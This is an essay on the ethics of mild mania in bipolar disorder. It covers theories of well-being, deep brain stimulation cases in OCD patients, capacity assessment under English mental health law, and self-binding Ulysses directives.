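According to objective theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Such a general list isn't enough to settle which state is better for Mr. M., because he might make friends and finish work in either. Favouring one of his two lives would require a more specific list, such as one with a few steady friendships ranked above many exciting new ones. A doctor who relied on that list would be imposing a picture of the good life on a patient who, part of the time, sincerely rejects it. Moore and colleagues therefore think that any objective theory that could be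 applied to Mr. M. carries substantial risks of paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good.

This is a stronger objection to using the theory than to the theory itself. Smoking forty cigarettes a day may be bad for a man who loves it, but it may still be wrong to lock his cigarettes away. Likewise, mild mania could be bad for Mr. M. even if nobody is entitled to stop it.

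Even so, a psychiatrist acting on an objective theory would need to know what belongs on the list. *Why the field of moral philosophy must guide any discussion on well-being* takes up this problem in response to Fava and Guidi, who propose euthymia as a framework for clinical work on well-being and use the word to mean something broader than a settled mood between episodes. The paper supports the attention to positive well-being but warns that psychiatrists will find it hard to foster well-being while staying relatively free of value judgements about how people ought to live.

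There might also be a case for elevated states on an objective-list theory. David Ho, the psychologist who has had manias without depressions, asks whether a life wholly without madness might be impoverished. According to BPS Research Digest, his goal is "to lead a dignified normal life enriched by madness". He is claiming that his episodes made his life fuller, not just that he enjoyed them. An objectivist would have to find out whether he really gained what he thinks he gained. If he was more generous, for instance, the people around him should have noticed.

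### Does it help to call the state an illness?

Moore and colleagues also consider the case in terms of autonomy, rationality, personal identity and illness, and find no straightforward answer either. They conclude that philosophy may not resolve a case like Mr. M.'s, but can make clinicians more sensitive to a patient's wishes and values. They also think philosophers should test their theories of well-being against mild mania because it is a real case.

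Two philosophers of health, Lennart Nordenfelt and David Seedhouse, wrote replies. Nordenfelt thinks it is better to analyse the case with a theory of health, and separates three questions: whether mild mania is a disease or illness, whether it significantly reduces Mr. M.'s health, and whether a doctor should recommend lithium. He answers yes to the first, but thinks the second requires a closer look at Mr. M.'s state of mind and general situation. He argues that even a yes to both would not imply that a doctor should recommend lithium, because other considerations also matter, especially ethical ones.

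Because of how Nordenfelt defines health and disease, he can be sure that Mr. M. has a disease but unsure whether it makes Mr. M. much less healthy. A person is completely healthy if their physical and mental state enables them to realise all their vital goals in accepted circumstances. A disease, as he defines it in *Health, Illness and Disease*, is a state or process in some part of the body that *tends* to reduce health. A disease may therefore not reduce a particular person's health much, just as an infection may cause no symptoms.

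The second question then depends on Mr. M.'s vital goals, which brings back the original difficulty. If his vital goals are whatever he currently aims at, the same mood may serve one set of goals and obstruct the other. Metapsychology's *Mental Health*, a book review, asks more generally who defines a person's vital goals and by what right. The reviewer doubts that anyone could write a psychiatry textbook if everybody can choose their own goals.

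Seedhouse replied in *The Trouble With Well-Being* (1994). His own theory of health, which he presents for health workers in *Health* (2001), is about the foundations people need for achievement. Under such a theory, we would ask what Mr. M. is equipped to do in each state before asking how good he feels. We would also have to know which achievements to equip him for.

Nordenfelt is surely right that a diagnosis does not settle what to recommend. In *What does Mental Health have to Do with Well-Being?*, Keller (2020) gives separate support for this by arguing that positive mental health, the presence of certain mental goods, can differ from well-being and sometimes conflicts with it. If so, a psychiatrist could show that lithium would improve Mr. M.'s mental health without showing that it would be good for him.

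### Happiness that is informed and one's own

Sumner later developed a theory that combines parts of hedonism and desire theory. On this account, as Schermer summarises it, well-being is authentic happiness. Happiness is satisfaction with one's life, which involves both experiencing it as fulfilling and judging that it is going well. It is authentic if the person knows the true conditions of their life and judges it by values that are really their own.

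Amira's good week meets this standard, because she was still glad of it after she knew how everything had turned out. Daniel's satisfaction in March was not authentic, because he was wrong about the restaurant. Both verdicts are sensible, and neither depends on how intense the pleasure was.

Mr. M. may pass Sumner's test both on and off medication, yet reach opposite judgments about the same period. Off medication, he may know exactly what he is doing and judge that his life is going well, then look back on those months once medicated, equally well informed, and think he wasted them. The requirement that his values be his own doesn't settle which judgment to accept, because he sincerely holds each set of values while he has it, and Sumner's theory provides no further way to choose between them.

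Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* makes a more general objection, that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from global desire theories, which count only a person's desires about their life as a whole. If that is true of Sumner's theory, we should expect it to have the same problem, since Mr. M. has two conflicting desires about his life as a whole.

Daniel Haybron, another philosopher of happiness, puts less weight on people's judgements. He thinks happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, which consists of their moods, their deeper emotions and how readily they fall into particular moods. Passing physical pleasures and mild amusement don't count. Hypomania easily qualifies as happiness on this view, because it affects how somebody responds to nearly everything. But Haybron also thinks that happiness contributes most to well-being when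 it expresses the person's emotional nature. An exuberant woman might be living against her nature if lithium makes her placid, and so might a quiet man if hypomania makes him loud.

This fits how some patients talk, but it is hard to apply to Mr. M. If he has cycled between two moods for most of his adult life, his emotional nature might be the calmer mood, the livelier one or the cycling itself. It is also unclear why fitting one's nature should matter so much. If a man who has been gloomy since childhood cheers up on an antidepressant, he does not seem worse off, even if gloom fits his nature better.

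Most of these accounts imply that Amira's week was good for her, but they either conflict on Mr. M.'s case or give no answer. The argument from well-being is therefore weakest when the consequences are mild, which is when a clinician would most need it. It is stronger when a person's satisfaction rests on a mistake, as Daniel's did.

### Two patients with an adjustable mood

Mr. M.'s mood and aims changed together, so it is hard to tell how much the mood alone contributed to his well-being. Mood is easier to separate from other changes in two patients with brain stimulators, because a doctor could raise their mood by changing a setting.

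In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that send electrical impulses to particular parts of the brain. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, for psychiatric conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had worked rather well on his symptoms. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

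| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control and his anxiety returned, much as Ruth's fast thoughts became frightening. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man accepted this, came to a few more checkups at most, and then stopped coming.

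In a 2012 paper about the case, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins proposed judging this kind of happiness by how it functions in the different parts of a person's life. They thought the benefit came in degrees, since changing the stimulator's settings could turn a healthy good mood into a hypomanic or manic one. They found no convincing intrinsic objection to using a stimulator to make even healthy people happier, but they objected on practical grounds, citing the lack of evidence that it helps, the risk of severe harm, and the cost.

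The functional test gives a clear answer in extreme cases. Nautilus also describes an American woman from a 1986 report whose doctors gave her an electrode for chronic pain and a device to control it. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and her hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger that adjusted the current. This is about as close as medicine has come to the wireheading button. Her life was plainly falling apart, even though she wanted the pleasure.

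The German man is a harder case because nobody knew how he would have functioned. He had tried 4 volts only during the adjustment session, which could show how he felt but not whether he would sleep, work or get on with people. Other patients' experience suggests that he was not unusual in wanting more. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had hypomanic phases lasting about two days after a change of settings, usually to a higher voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed the phases and wished they had lasted longer, though two found the energy and high spirits a bit too much. Synofzik's caution was reasonable without better evidence, but a few closely watched weeks at a slightly higher setting could have supplied some.

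Applying the functional test to Mr. M. means looking at his work, sleep and relationships in each state. Under this test, less of a good thing may also be better for him. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* makes this point about empathy, since a person with too much of it may attend to other people's feelings and neglect their own basic needs. A drug that moderated Mr. M.'s mood could likewise improve his life.

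The test has two weaknesses. First, what counts as functioning well depends on what a person is trying to do, and Mr. M. is trying to do different things in different states. Second, the test seems to treat good feeling as valuable only for what it makes possible. If a retired man with few obligations felt blissful every afternoon and it affected nothing else, a purely functional assessment would assign no value to the bliss, although it seems to be the sort of thing that makes a life pleasant.

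The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described the second patient, a young woman with OCD, in a Dutch newspaper interview, and Schermer discusses her case. After her operation, one setting of the device made her suddenly very happy but did not reduce her compulsions. She asked Denys to leave it as it was, because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints and not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

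A hedonist would say that she was better off with the stimulator on. Schermer doubts this, citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because besides good experiences we want to do things and live in contact with reality. A stimulator that produces only a mood may do even less for its user than the machine would. Schermer also suggests that happiness is meaningful only if it has a reason, such as good news, and not merely a cause, such as an electric current.

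If that is right, it counts against many elevated states, because they persist through neutral and even unpleasant events. But it also counts against a sunny temperament, the effect of a strong coffee and any calm from lithium. We don't usually think that people who wake up cheerful for no reason are less well off than they feel. The objection is more convincing when the mood hides something the person needs to deal with. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, based on interviews with 14 patients, quotes one who recalls becoming happier and less anxious but also "somewhat more indifferent". A person who no longer minds their compulsions may stop trying to get rid of them.

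Schermer prefers Sumner's theory to hedonism and thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that the stimulation improved the woman's well-being. She argues that if the woman understood that the device caused her mood and that she was as impaired as before, she would probably conclude that it did not make her life more satisfying. That prediction is doubtful. The woman asked Denys to keep the settings, so she apparently knew the device caused her mood, and she almost certainly noticed her own compulsions. She seems to have been informed, as Sumner's theory requires, and she still wanted to feel that way.

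Schermer accepts that she might reasonably have preferred to keep the device on if the alternative was to be anxious and depressed as well as disabled. If she was well informed and judged that her life went better with it, we should conclude that it did. Her new mood might have affected her values or her ability to decide. Schermer compares her with a Parkinson's patient whose stimulation may have left him unable to decide for himself, but notes that nothing in Denys's account suggests she had lost that ability. The more serious uncertainty is that she had been happy for only a short time. She might have changed her mind after a month of being cheerful and washing her hands all day, but she was not given that long.

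### Is happiness a doctor's business?

Denys said that doctors should relieve suffering and not trade in happiness, but he did not say that the woman's happiness was bad for her. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, similarly told Nautilus that making people happy is not her job. She brings her patients "from minus 10 to 0", and what they do from there is up to them.

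Whether this is right depends partly on what health is. Schermer points out that if health is normal functioning for our species, making the woman happier without reducing her symptoms falls outside medicine. On Nordenfelt's definition it might fall inside, because being happy could be one of her vital goals. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which would make nearly everything a medical concern. Bortolotti, in *Doctors without 'Disorders'*, questions whether a problem must involve a disorder to deserve medical attention. Doctors already do many things that cure no disease, such as performing cosmetic surgery and prescribing beta blockers for stage fright.

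Schermer still finds good reasons to limit what doctors have to do. Neurosurgeons are scarce, and their time is better spent on people who can't walk than on people who want to be more cheerful. Doctors have no special training in how to live. The public might also trust them less if they sold good moods, especially with an experimental device. *Managing the moral expansion of medicine* notes that problems of harm, power and professional integrity may remain even when patients pay for themselves.

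These reasons explain why a particular doctor may decline to provide happiness, much as an electrician may decline to fix the roof, but they don't show that the happiness is worthless or that someone else would be wrong to provide it. They are also weaker in Denys's case than in most, because the surgeon had already implanted the electrodes and the patient was asking Denys to leave a setting alone. He would have had a better reason to refuse if he needed to change the setting to find one that relieved her compulsions.

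The division of labour is even less help to a doctor who wants to treat Mr. M., because if happiness is not a doctor's concern, a patient's being too happy is not a medical reason to intervene. The patients with stimulators were asking doctors to produce or maintain a good mood, whereas Mr. M., when he refuses lithium, is asking them not to take one away. Schermer argues that respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted intrusions but does not entitle them to whatever treatment they ask for. That principle allowed Synofzik to refuse the extra voltage, and it supports Mr. M.'s refusal of the tablets.

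## When may a refusal made in an elevated state be overruled?

Respect for autonomy protects a refusal only if the person was able to make the decision. When doctors doubt that a patient in an elevated state can decide about treatment, they usually assess how the patient is reaching the decision. Relatives are more likely to say "this isn't him", meaning that the wish to stay elevated is part of the illness.

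### The four steps of the capacity test

In England and Wales the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. An assessor needs evidence that something is impairing or disturbing the person's mind or brain, and that because of it the person cannot make this particular decision. A person cannot make a decision if they are unable to do any one of these things:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision
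2. retain that information
3. use or weigh it as part of making the decision
4. communicate the decision, by speech or any other means

The official notes to the Act call this a "functional" test because it examines how a person makes a decision. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity.

Suppose Daniel refuses lithium in March, while he is setting up the restaurant. His psychiatrist tells him that he is probably manic and explains what the drug would do and what may happen without it. Daniel can put all this in his own words and repeat it ten minutes later, and he has no trouble communicating. The difficult step is weighing the information. He cheerfully agrees that people in his state often lose their savings, but then he orders the ovens, and the risk seems to play no part in his decision.

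It is hard to tell from the outside whether Daniel has weighed the risk. A mountaineer who knows the death rate and climbs anyway has weighed the risk and accepted it, and Daniel might give the same answers. The assessor has to find out whether the risk could ever have counted against Daniel's plan, for instance by asking what would change his mind.

*What it is like to be manic* (2024) argues that capacity assessments can pass people who should fail, because mania can make a person's experience of the future inflexible and so impair their ability to value things. If Daniel cannot imagine June feeling any different from March, he may list June's losses accurately and still give them no real value. Martin and colleagues also found that people's insight into their condition was impaired unevenly across time. They interviewed a small number of articulate, severely ill people during acute mania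 and had no control group, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

### How often do people with mania lack capacity?

Among people in hospital with mania, the proportion found to lack capacity ranges from 62% to nearly all. The high figure comes from Owen, David and colleagues (2009), who found in *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* that 22 of 23 people with mania lacked capacity to decide about their main treatment. They assessed people within days of admission to the Maudsley Hospital in London and based their judgements partly on the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a semi-structured interview. NEJM Clinician reports 97% from an earlier paper, but that paper covers the same wards and period, so it is not independent confirmation.

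*Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania* (Beckett and Chaplin, 2006) found that 19 of 50 inpatients (38%) had capacity. Nearly all could communicate a choice, 67% could weigh the information, 64% could retain it and only 44% could understand it. These results seem to contradict the idea that mania mainly affects weighing, although Daniel could answer all the questions used to test weighing well. The interviewers asked what effect the treatment would have, what might happen if the patient stopped it, and whether the patient had thought of alternatives.

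The two studies probably differ so much partly because of whom they assessed. Beckett and Chaplin went back to patients who had at first been too ill to agree to take part, once they had improved. The researchers also interpreted the law differently. Owen and colleagues took "using" information to mean appreciating it, which includes recognizing that it applies to oneself. On that reading, a patient who fully understands mania but denies having it will fail the test. Beckett and Chaplin dropped their separate test of whether patients believed the information applied to them because the Act does not list it, although one of their questions about understanding still partly covered it.

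Routine records give a figure between the two. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found that 69% of people admitted with bipolar disorder who were assessed lacked capacity. But only 12% of bipolar admissions had a documented assessment, and doctors may mostly assess patients whose capacity they already doubt. Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, call the evidence on bipolar disorder very limited and conflicting. They cite one study in which inpatients with mania or hypomania did worse than outpatients at understanding and reasoning, but not at appreciation.

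The philosopher Samuel Director argues in *Bipolar Disorder and Competence* that many people with mania can make valid decisions, and estimates from four studies that about 26% of manic patients were competent. The estimate is shaky because it appears to count some of the Maudsley patients twice and to treat all 131 people in an Italian study as having bipolar disorder. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* describes those 131 people more broadly as patients with an acute psychotic episode.

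Director's stronger point is that these studies took place almost entirely in hospitals, so they miss people whose manias never put them there. They also provide very little evidence about hypomania. Amira is at home and has no psychosis or marked impairment, so the rate of incapacity among manic inpatients is no reason to think she can't decide whether to take a tablet.

### Treatment that does not depend on capacity

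Even if Daniel has capacity, a hospital may be able to treat him against his will. Detention in England and Wales comes under a separate law, the *Mental Health Act 1983*, and depends on mental disorder and risk. Once a hospital has detained someone, section 63 of that Act allows it to treat the mental disorder without consent, except with treatments that have their own safeguards. After three months of medication, for example, the hospital needs the patient's valid consent or an independent doctor's approval to continue it.

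If Daniel had capacity and broke his wrist while detained, he could refuse surgery for a foolish reason or for none, but he could not refuse an antipsychotic in the same way.

The two laws can therefore lead to opposite results for the same patient. In Beckett and Chaplin's sample, 14 of the 33 detained patients had capacity, while 12 of the 17 voluntary patients lacked it. The hospital was presumably relying on agreement from those 12 even though they could not decide for themselves. Beckett and Chaplin infer that the clinicians had either not assessed capacity or not let it affect their decision to detain.

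The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, but none of its provisions in force by mid-2026 gives a capable detained patient a new right to refuse lithium. Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025* explains that the new Act amends the 1983 Act, which remains the source of the law on detention and treatment. The parts that took effect in February 2026 cover matters such as transfers from prison to hospital and conditional discharge, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, which gives no timetable for the rest. Mental Health Law Online reports that two more sections, on human rights in some private care and on a duty to notify incidents, took effect in April. The first major phase is expected in 2027, according to Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*.

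Scotland's 2003 mental health Act already includes "impaired decision making" among its criteria for compulsion, and Owen and colleagues think this is difficult to separate from incapacity. A Scottish patient who is still ill but can again decide about treatment therefore has an argument against compulsion that an English patient lacks. Some American states have also adopted a capacity test for detention, which the American Psychiatric Association recommended in 1983.

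Beckett and Chaplin note that a capacity test might have led to the release of some of their detained patients but also to the detention of some voluntary ones. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* reports a standing objection that people with self-destructive wishes can pass the usual capacity tests even when they are a danger to themselves. Someone who finds that result unacceptable may look for a fault in the refusal other than incapacity.

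### Does the refusal belong to the person?

The argument from authenticity runs roughly as follows:

1. We should respect a refusal because it expresses what the person values.
2. The wish to stay high comes from the illness and not from the person's own values.
3. Overruling that wish therefore does not overrule the person.

If the argument works, it applies even to a patient who passes every step of the capacity test. But its second premise is a claim about which of a person's moods is really theirs, and people with bipolar disorder disagree about that.

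Some would accept it. For *A qualitative exploration of how people with bipolar disorder consider risk-taking*, a researcher interviewed eight people with bipolar I disorder while they were euthymic. They felt that the risks they took when euthymic reflected who they were, and that they were not their true selves in mania or depression. They disliked the identities other people had given them during episodes, such as "the performer". Still, some were confused about which of their traits were symptoms and which were personality. They were also euthymic when they gave these answers, and a person in an elevated state might be just as sure that the elevated self was the real one.

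Others have felt that treatment made them less like themselves. Lodge missed the person he had been in 1994, and many patients in the survey of attitudes thought that mood stabilizers can alter personality. One woman told Ponticiello and colleagues that when she was hypomanic she could tell her family directly what she needed, whereas otherwise she would say that everything was fine. This was hard on them, but she thought they had all grown as a result. Hypomania seems to have helped her express needs she already had, so it would be strange to attribute those needs to the illness.

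A more careful version of the argument requires stable values and avoids the idea of a true self. According to Director, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that a competent person needs values that are at least minimally consistent, stable and affirmed. Daniel's values in March were not stable, since he had given them up by June.

Director replies with counterexamples. A conservative Christian loses his faith after a friend dies, has casual sex with several people, and regains his faith within weeks. His values changed fast and then changed back, but it seems wrong to say he didn't consent to the sex. The change may also be involuntary. Bertrand Russell realised on a bicycle ride that he no longer loved his wife, and he could still make his own decision to divorce. In a third case, a thrifty man orders a $500 steak on impulse and regrets it when the bill comes. He can't demand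 his money back, even though his change of values was both brief and involuntary.

These cases show that a short-lived or unchosen value can still be the person's own. They give weaker support to decisions made in mania, because none of the people in them has trouble reasoning. The steak case also involves a waiter who needs to rely on what customers order, whereas nobody is relying on Daniel to refuse lithium. An objector might add that manic changes of value, unlike ordinary ones, do not respond to reasons. Director thinks this standard is too strict, because people often act without reasons, for example when they absent-mindedly pet a dog. But petting a dog is not a change of values, so the example does not answer the objection.

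The argument from authenticity also undermines consent. If a wish is not mine because an altered brain state produced it, then Daniel's wish to stay on lithium, formed while lithium is affecting his brain, may not be his either. Declaring the medicated state the authentic one would avoid this problem only by assuming what the argument was supposed to prove. A sudden reversal of somebody's values is a good reason to assess their capacity carefully, but it does not justify overruling their refusal if the assessment finds that they have capacity.

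### Deciding as if everything were urgent

Porter's view that mania makes everything feel urgent can explain what goes wrong in manic decisions without our having to decide which self is the real one. We can weigh most of our reasons against others or ignore them, but a few are requirements, which we cannot set aside and which determine what to do. Porter argues that in mania, ordinary reasons feel like requirements.

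Porter (2024) observes in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency* that we can criticise people for neglecting the urgency of a situation even if what they do seems adequate. In Porter's example of a library fire, a firefighter still has a reason not to soak rare books, but it would be a mistake to stop and weigh it. Someone in mania treats a business idea or a joke as if it were as urgent as the fire.

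This helps explain how Daniel can pass the first two steps of the capacity test but fail the third. He knows his sister may lose her money, just as the firefighter knows the books will get wet. But the restaurant feels like something he must do, so he never weighs the risk to her money.

The account also suggests that a psychiatrist can ask Daniel to sleep on the decision and talk again on Thursday, since few people need to stop lithium immediately. If he still refuses, and can now discuss what he might lose, urgency is less likely to explain his refusal. The delay may not help in severe mania because, as Porter notes, people cannot step out of it at will as they can with a board game. Waiting is also risky if the episode is getting worse.

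Porter gives two reasons for thinking that autonomy survives mania. First, people in mania often exaggerate reasons that are real, as anyone does when their bicycle is stolen. Second, they remain answerable for their views, because they are eager to explain their projects at length. The second reason is doubtful, since a man can talk about his restaurant for hours without taking in any objections, and an assessor needs to know whether he can take them in.

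Even if Porter is right about autonomy in general, a person could keep the basic abilities that autonomy requires and still be unable to weigh a particular decision. Porter's account is therefore compatible with overruling some refusals, although Porter worries more about people who dismiss everything a manic person does as a product of the illness.

### Is praising the highs a symptom?

One of Porter's cases shows how easily such dismissal can happen. The psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger gave a manic patient, Olga Blum, a copy of Goethe's *Faust*. She said she was relieved to have been born after Goethe, because otherwise she would have had to write it herself. Binswanger examined the remark for what it revealed about manic grandiosity. Porter thinks she may have meant that the book was too good for the world to be without. We can't tell from the remark alone who is right, but a doctor who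 already knows that a patient is manic can easily attribute anything she says to the mania. One person Ponticiello and colleagues interviewed complained that others could dismiss a true report of injustice as a symptom.

Praising the highs can bring the same response, as Raphael found with clinicians. If a patient says that hypomania is wonderful and refuses lithium, the refusal may be taken as a sign that they lack insight, and this lack of insight then becomes the reason to disregard the refusal.

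Owen and colleagues' results bear on this worry. They measured insight on a scale scored out of 28, which covered awareness of being ill, recognising symptoms as abnormal, and compliance with treatment. Among patients with bipolar disorder, the score separated those with and without capacity almost perfectly (0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But five of the six bipolar patients with capacity were depressed, so the comparison was mostly between manic and depressed people, and is weak evidence of what distinguishes manic patients with capacity from those without it. The same researcher also appears to have assessed both insight and capacity, so one judgement could have influenced the other.

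If the link between insight and capacity were circular because the insight score counts treatment refusal, the compliance questions should have predicted capacity best. Among patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders, they did no better than the questions about recognising symptoms (0.86 against 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance). A subtler problem remains, because the symptom questions ask whether the patient regards as abnormal something the interviewer has already judged to be a symptom. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is therefore only as good as the earlier clinical assessment. They also cite the legal scholar Kate Diesfeld, who objects that insight has no clear legal definition and that using it as an extra test weakens the protection of patients' liberty.

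In Beckett and Chaplin's study, only two of the 21 patients who had never been depressed had capacity, compared with 15 of the 24 who had been depressed. People who have been through a depression may know better what can follow a high, which would help them decide. Or they may be readier to agree with the doctor. The numbers are small, but if the second explanation is right, assessors might be more likely to find somebody like David Ho incapable of refusing treatment, even though he has less to gain from it than most patients do.

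An assessor can reduce the risk of misjudging a refusal by separating the patient's praise for the elevated state from their predictions about it. A patient who says "Last spring was the best month of my life" is describing an experience, and is the authority on how it felt. "I can't get ill again" is a prediction, and a history of relapse is evidence against it. A patient who says "I may end up in hospital, and I'd still rather have it" is praising the state while showing awareness of the danger. It would also help if assessors decided before the interview what a capable refusal would sound like, because an assessor who cannot imagine one is testing whether the patient agrees.

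### A refusal made in euthymia

Suppose Amira has now been on lithium for a year and in her ordinary mood for the last four months. She sleeps eight hours a night. She tells her psychiatrist that she has bipolar disorder, that the lithium is probably working, and that if she stops she may become depressed or manic, perhaps quite soon. She wants to stop anyway, because she would like more weeks like that one.

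She can clearly do all four things the capacity test requires, and research gives no general reason to doubt that people who are well can do them. Morena and colleagues describe a study of outpatients with few symptoms in which those with bipolar disorder scored lower than healthy people on understanding, but not on appreciation or reasoning. The evidence on everyday decision-making in euthymia is mixed, although the study of risk-taking cites a review of 20 studies that found decision-making preserved. Mental health law is unlikely to help her psychiatrist either, because a hospital has little ground to detain a woman who is well and living quietly at home.

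The other objections to a refusal fail in Amira's case too. She has had the same wish for months, so urgency doesn't explain it. She has insight, since she agrees with her psychiatrist about the diagnosis and the risks. The argument from authenticity now supports her, because she is refusing in the mood that its defenders regard as her real one.

Her psychiatrist might suspect that hypomania has already begun. This is worth checking by asking about her sleep, talking to her husband if she agrees, and asking her the same question again in a few weeks. If nothing changes, the psychiatrist should drop the suspicion. If the longing itself were treated as a trace of the illness, nobody could ever competently refuse lithium for this reason, in any mood. By the same reasoning, a former drinker who misses wine would be unfit to decide whether to have a glass.

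If Amira had said in the same calm mood that she wanted to stay on lithium, her psychiatrist would have accepted her decision without a second interview. It is also inconsistent to treat the same judgement as good enough for accepting the drug but too poor for refusing it.

Amira may still be making a mistake. If her illness includes long depressions that lithium prevents, she will probably feel worse over the next few years without it, and her psychiatrist should tell her so as persuasively as the evidence allows. The psychiatrist can also help her reduce the dose slowly, agree with her on early warning signs, and suggest that she protect her savings or write a self-binding directive. But competent people are entitled to make mistakes about their own happiness, and neither capacity nor authenticity gives anyone a reason to stop her.

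Her refusal covers the decision she is making now. If she is manic by the autumn and refuses treatment again, her doctors will have to reassess her capacity, and she may no longer have it.

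## Can a decision made in one mood bind the same person in another?

Now that Daniel regrets the restaurant, he can ask his doctors to stop him next time. A self-binding directive is an advance instruction that a person wants followed even if they object to it during a later episode. Someone with bipolar disorder would normally use one to ask for hospital treatment sooner than doctors could otherwise impose it.

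These documents are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without going to his death. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. The comparison suits euphoria because the song was delightful and he knew he could not resist it. But the ropes let Ulysses hear the song and prevented only the harm, while a patient whose directive leads to medication loses the euphoria as well. An arrangement that kept Daniel away from the bank without changing his mood would be a closer parallel.

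### How a directive works

In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (2015), Gergel and Owen argue for these directives through the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician. He has had manic episodes since early adulthood, each lasting a few months, and has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed, and somebody took his car. When he is well, he understands his illness and accepts that medication treats mania, but he doubts that taking it between episodes prevents the next one. He therefore cares more about being treated early in an episode than about taking medication to prevent one.

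At the start of an episode, P resists treatment and seems to be in control, so he usually falls below the threshold for compulsion. By the time he crosses it, much of the damage has happened. Although he says he hates section 3 of the Mental Health Act, which allows up to six months in hospital at first, he has asked doctors for three years to detain him under it as soon as an episode begins. His warning signs include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

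P's problem is common. Matthé Scholten, an ethicist quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), says that social and financial damage often occurs before the health risk is great enough to permit compulsory treatment, and that people regret the damage afterwards.

The scheme that Gergel and Owen propose would work like this:

1. While the person is well, they write the directive with a clinician who knows their history. The clinician checks that they have capacity, that nobody is pressing them, and that the treatment is one the clinician recommends in the light of earlier episodes.
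2. The person lists the behaviours that usually mark the start of an episode, and can specify how many must appear.
3. When those behaviours appear, the clinical team offers the agreed treatment.
4. If the person refuses, assessors test their capacity at once, using the directive as evidence.
5. If the person lacks capacity, the hospital detains and treats them as the directive sets out, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees this in the usual way.
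6. The person can change or revoke the directive whenever they have capacity, but not when they lack it.

Gergel and Owen would not give relatives a formal role, because relatives may apply pressure and because a manic person may turn against whoever can enforce the document. They also think the idea of making the document should come mainly from the patient.

Under this scheme, the warning signs lead to a capacity assessment, not directly to treatment. Gergel and Owen argue that anyone with capacity must be free to change their mind, so they reject some writers' view that the whole purpose of a Ulysses contract is to bind a person who is still competent. They cite a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Without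 a capacity assessment, she could be detained for ordinary holiday generosity.

But requiring incapacity is in tension with the directive's purpose of bringing treatment forward, because the earlier doctors act, the more likely it is that the person can still decide. Gergel and Owen reply that someone in early mania can give a consistent account of themselves that misleads an assessor who knows only how they are that day. The directive gives the assessor the person's history. If Daniel is normally cautious with money and has listed sudden business plans as a warning sign, his fluent case for the restaurant is less reassuring.

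This is useful evidence, but it isn't enough by itself. If disagreeing with your own directive proved incapacity, you could never change your mind about it. Assessors would still have to show that Daniel could not weigh the risk to his sister's money. The scheme will therefore help most when a person loses capacity well before they look dangerous. Gergel and Owen do not estimate how long that interval usually is.

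### What people with bipolar disorder think of the idea

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) published the largest survey on the question, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire about planning care in advance to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 565 explained their view of self-binding clearly enough for the researchers to use. Of these, 82% endorsed it, 12% rejected it and 7% were ambivalent.

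Several features of the survey suggest that 82% overstates real demand. Ambivalent people were the least likely to explain their answers, and the share in favour among all 932 respondents was 77%. Fewer people, 69%, favoured including a self-binding clause in their own directive, according to a figure from the same survey cited in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The response rate, counting carers as well, was under 6%, and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea".

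The question also didn't mention compulsory treatment. It described a person who wants their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Such a plan could also include a request to stay at home, and one opponent objected that a patient who had made that request might be dangerous and need a hospital. The 82% therefore supported following a plan made when well, whatever it contained. That figure doesn't measure how many would ask doctors to end an episode of euphoria.

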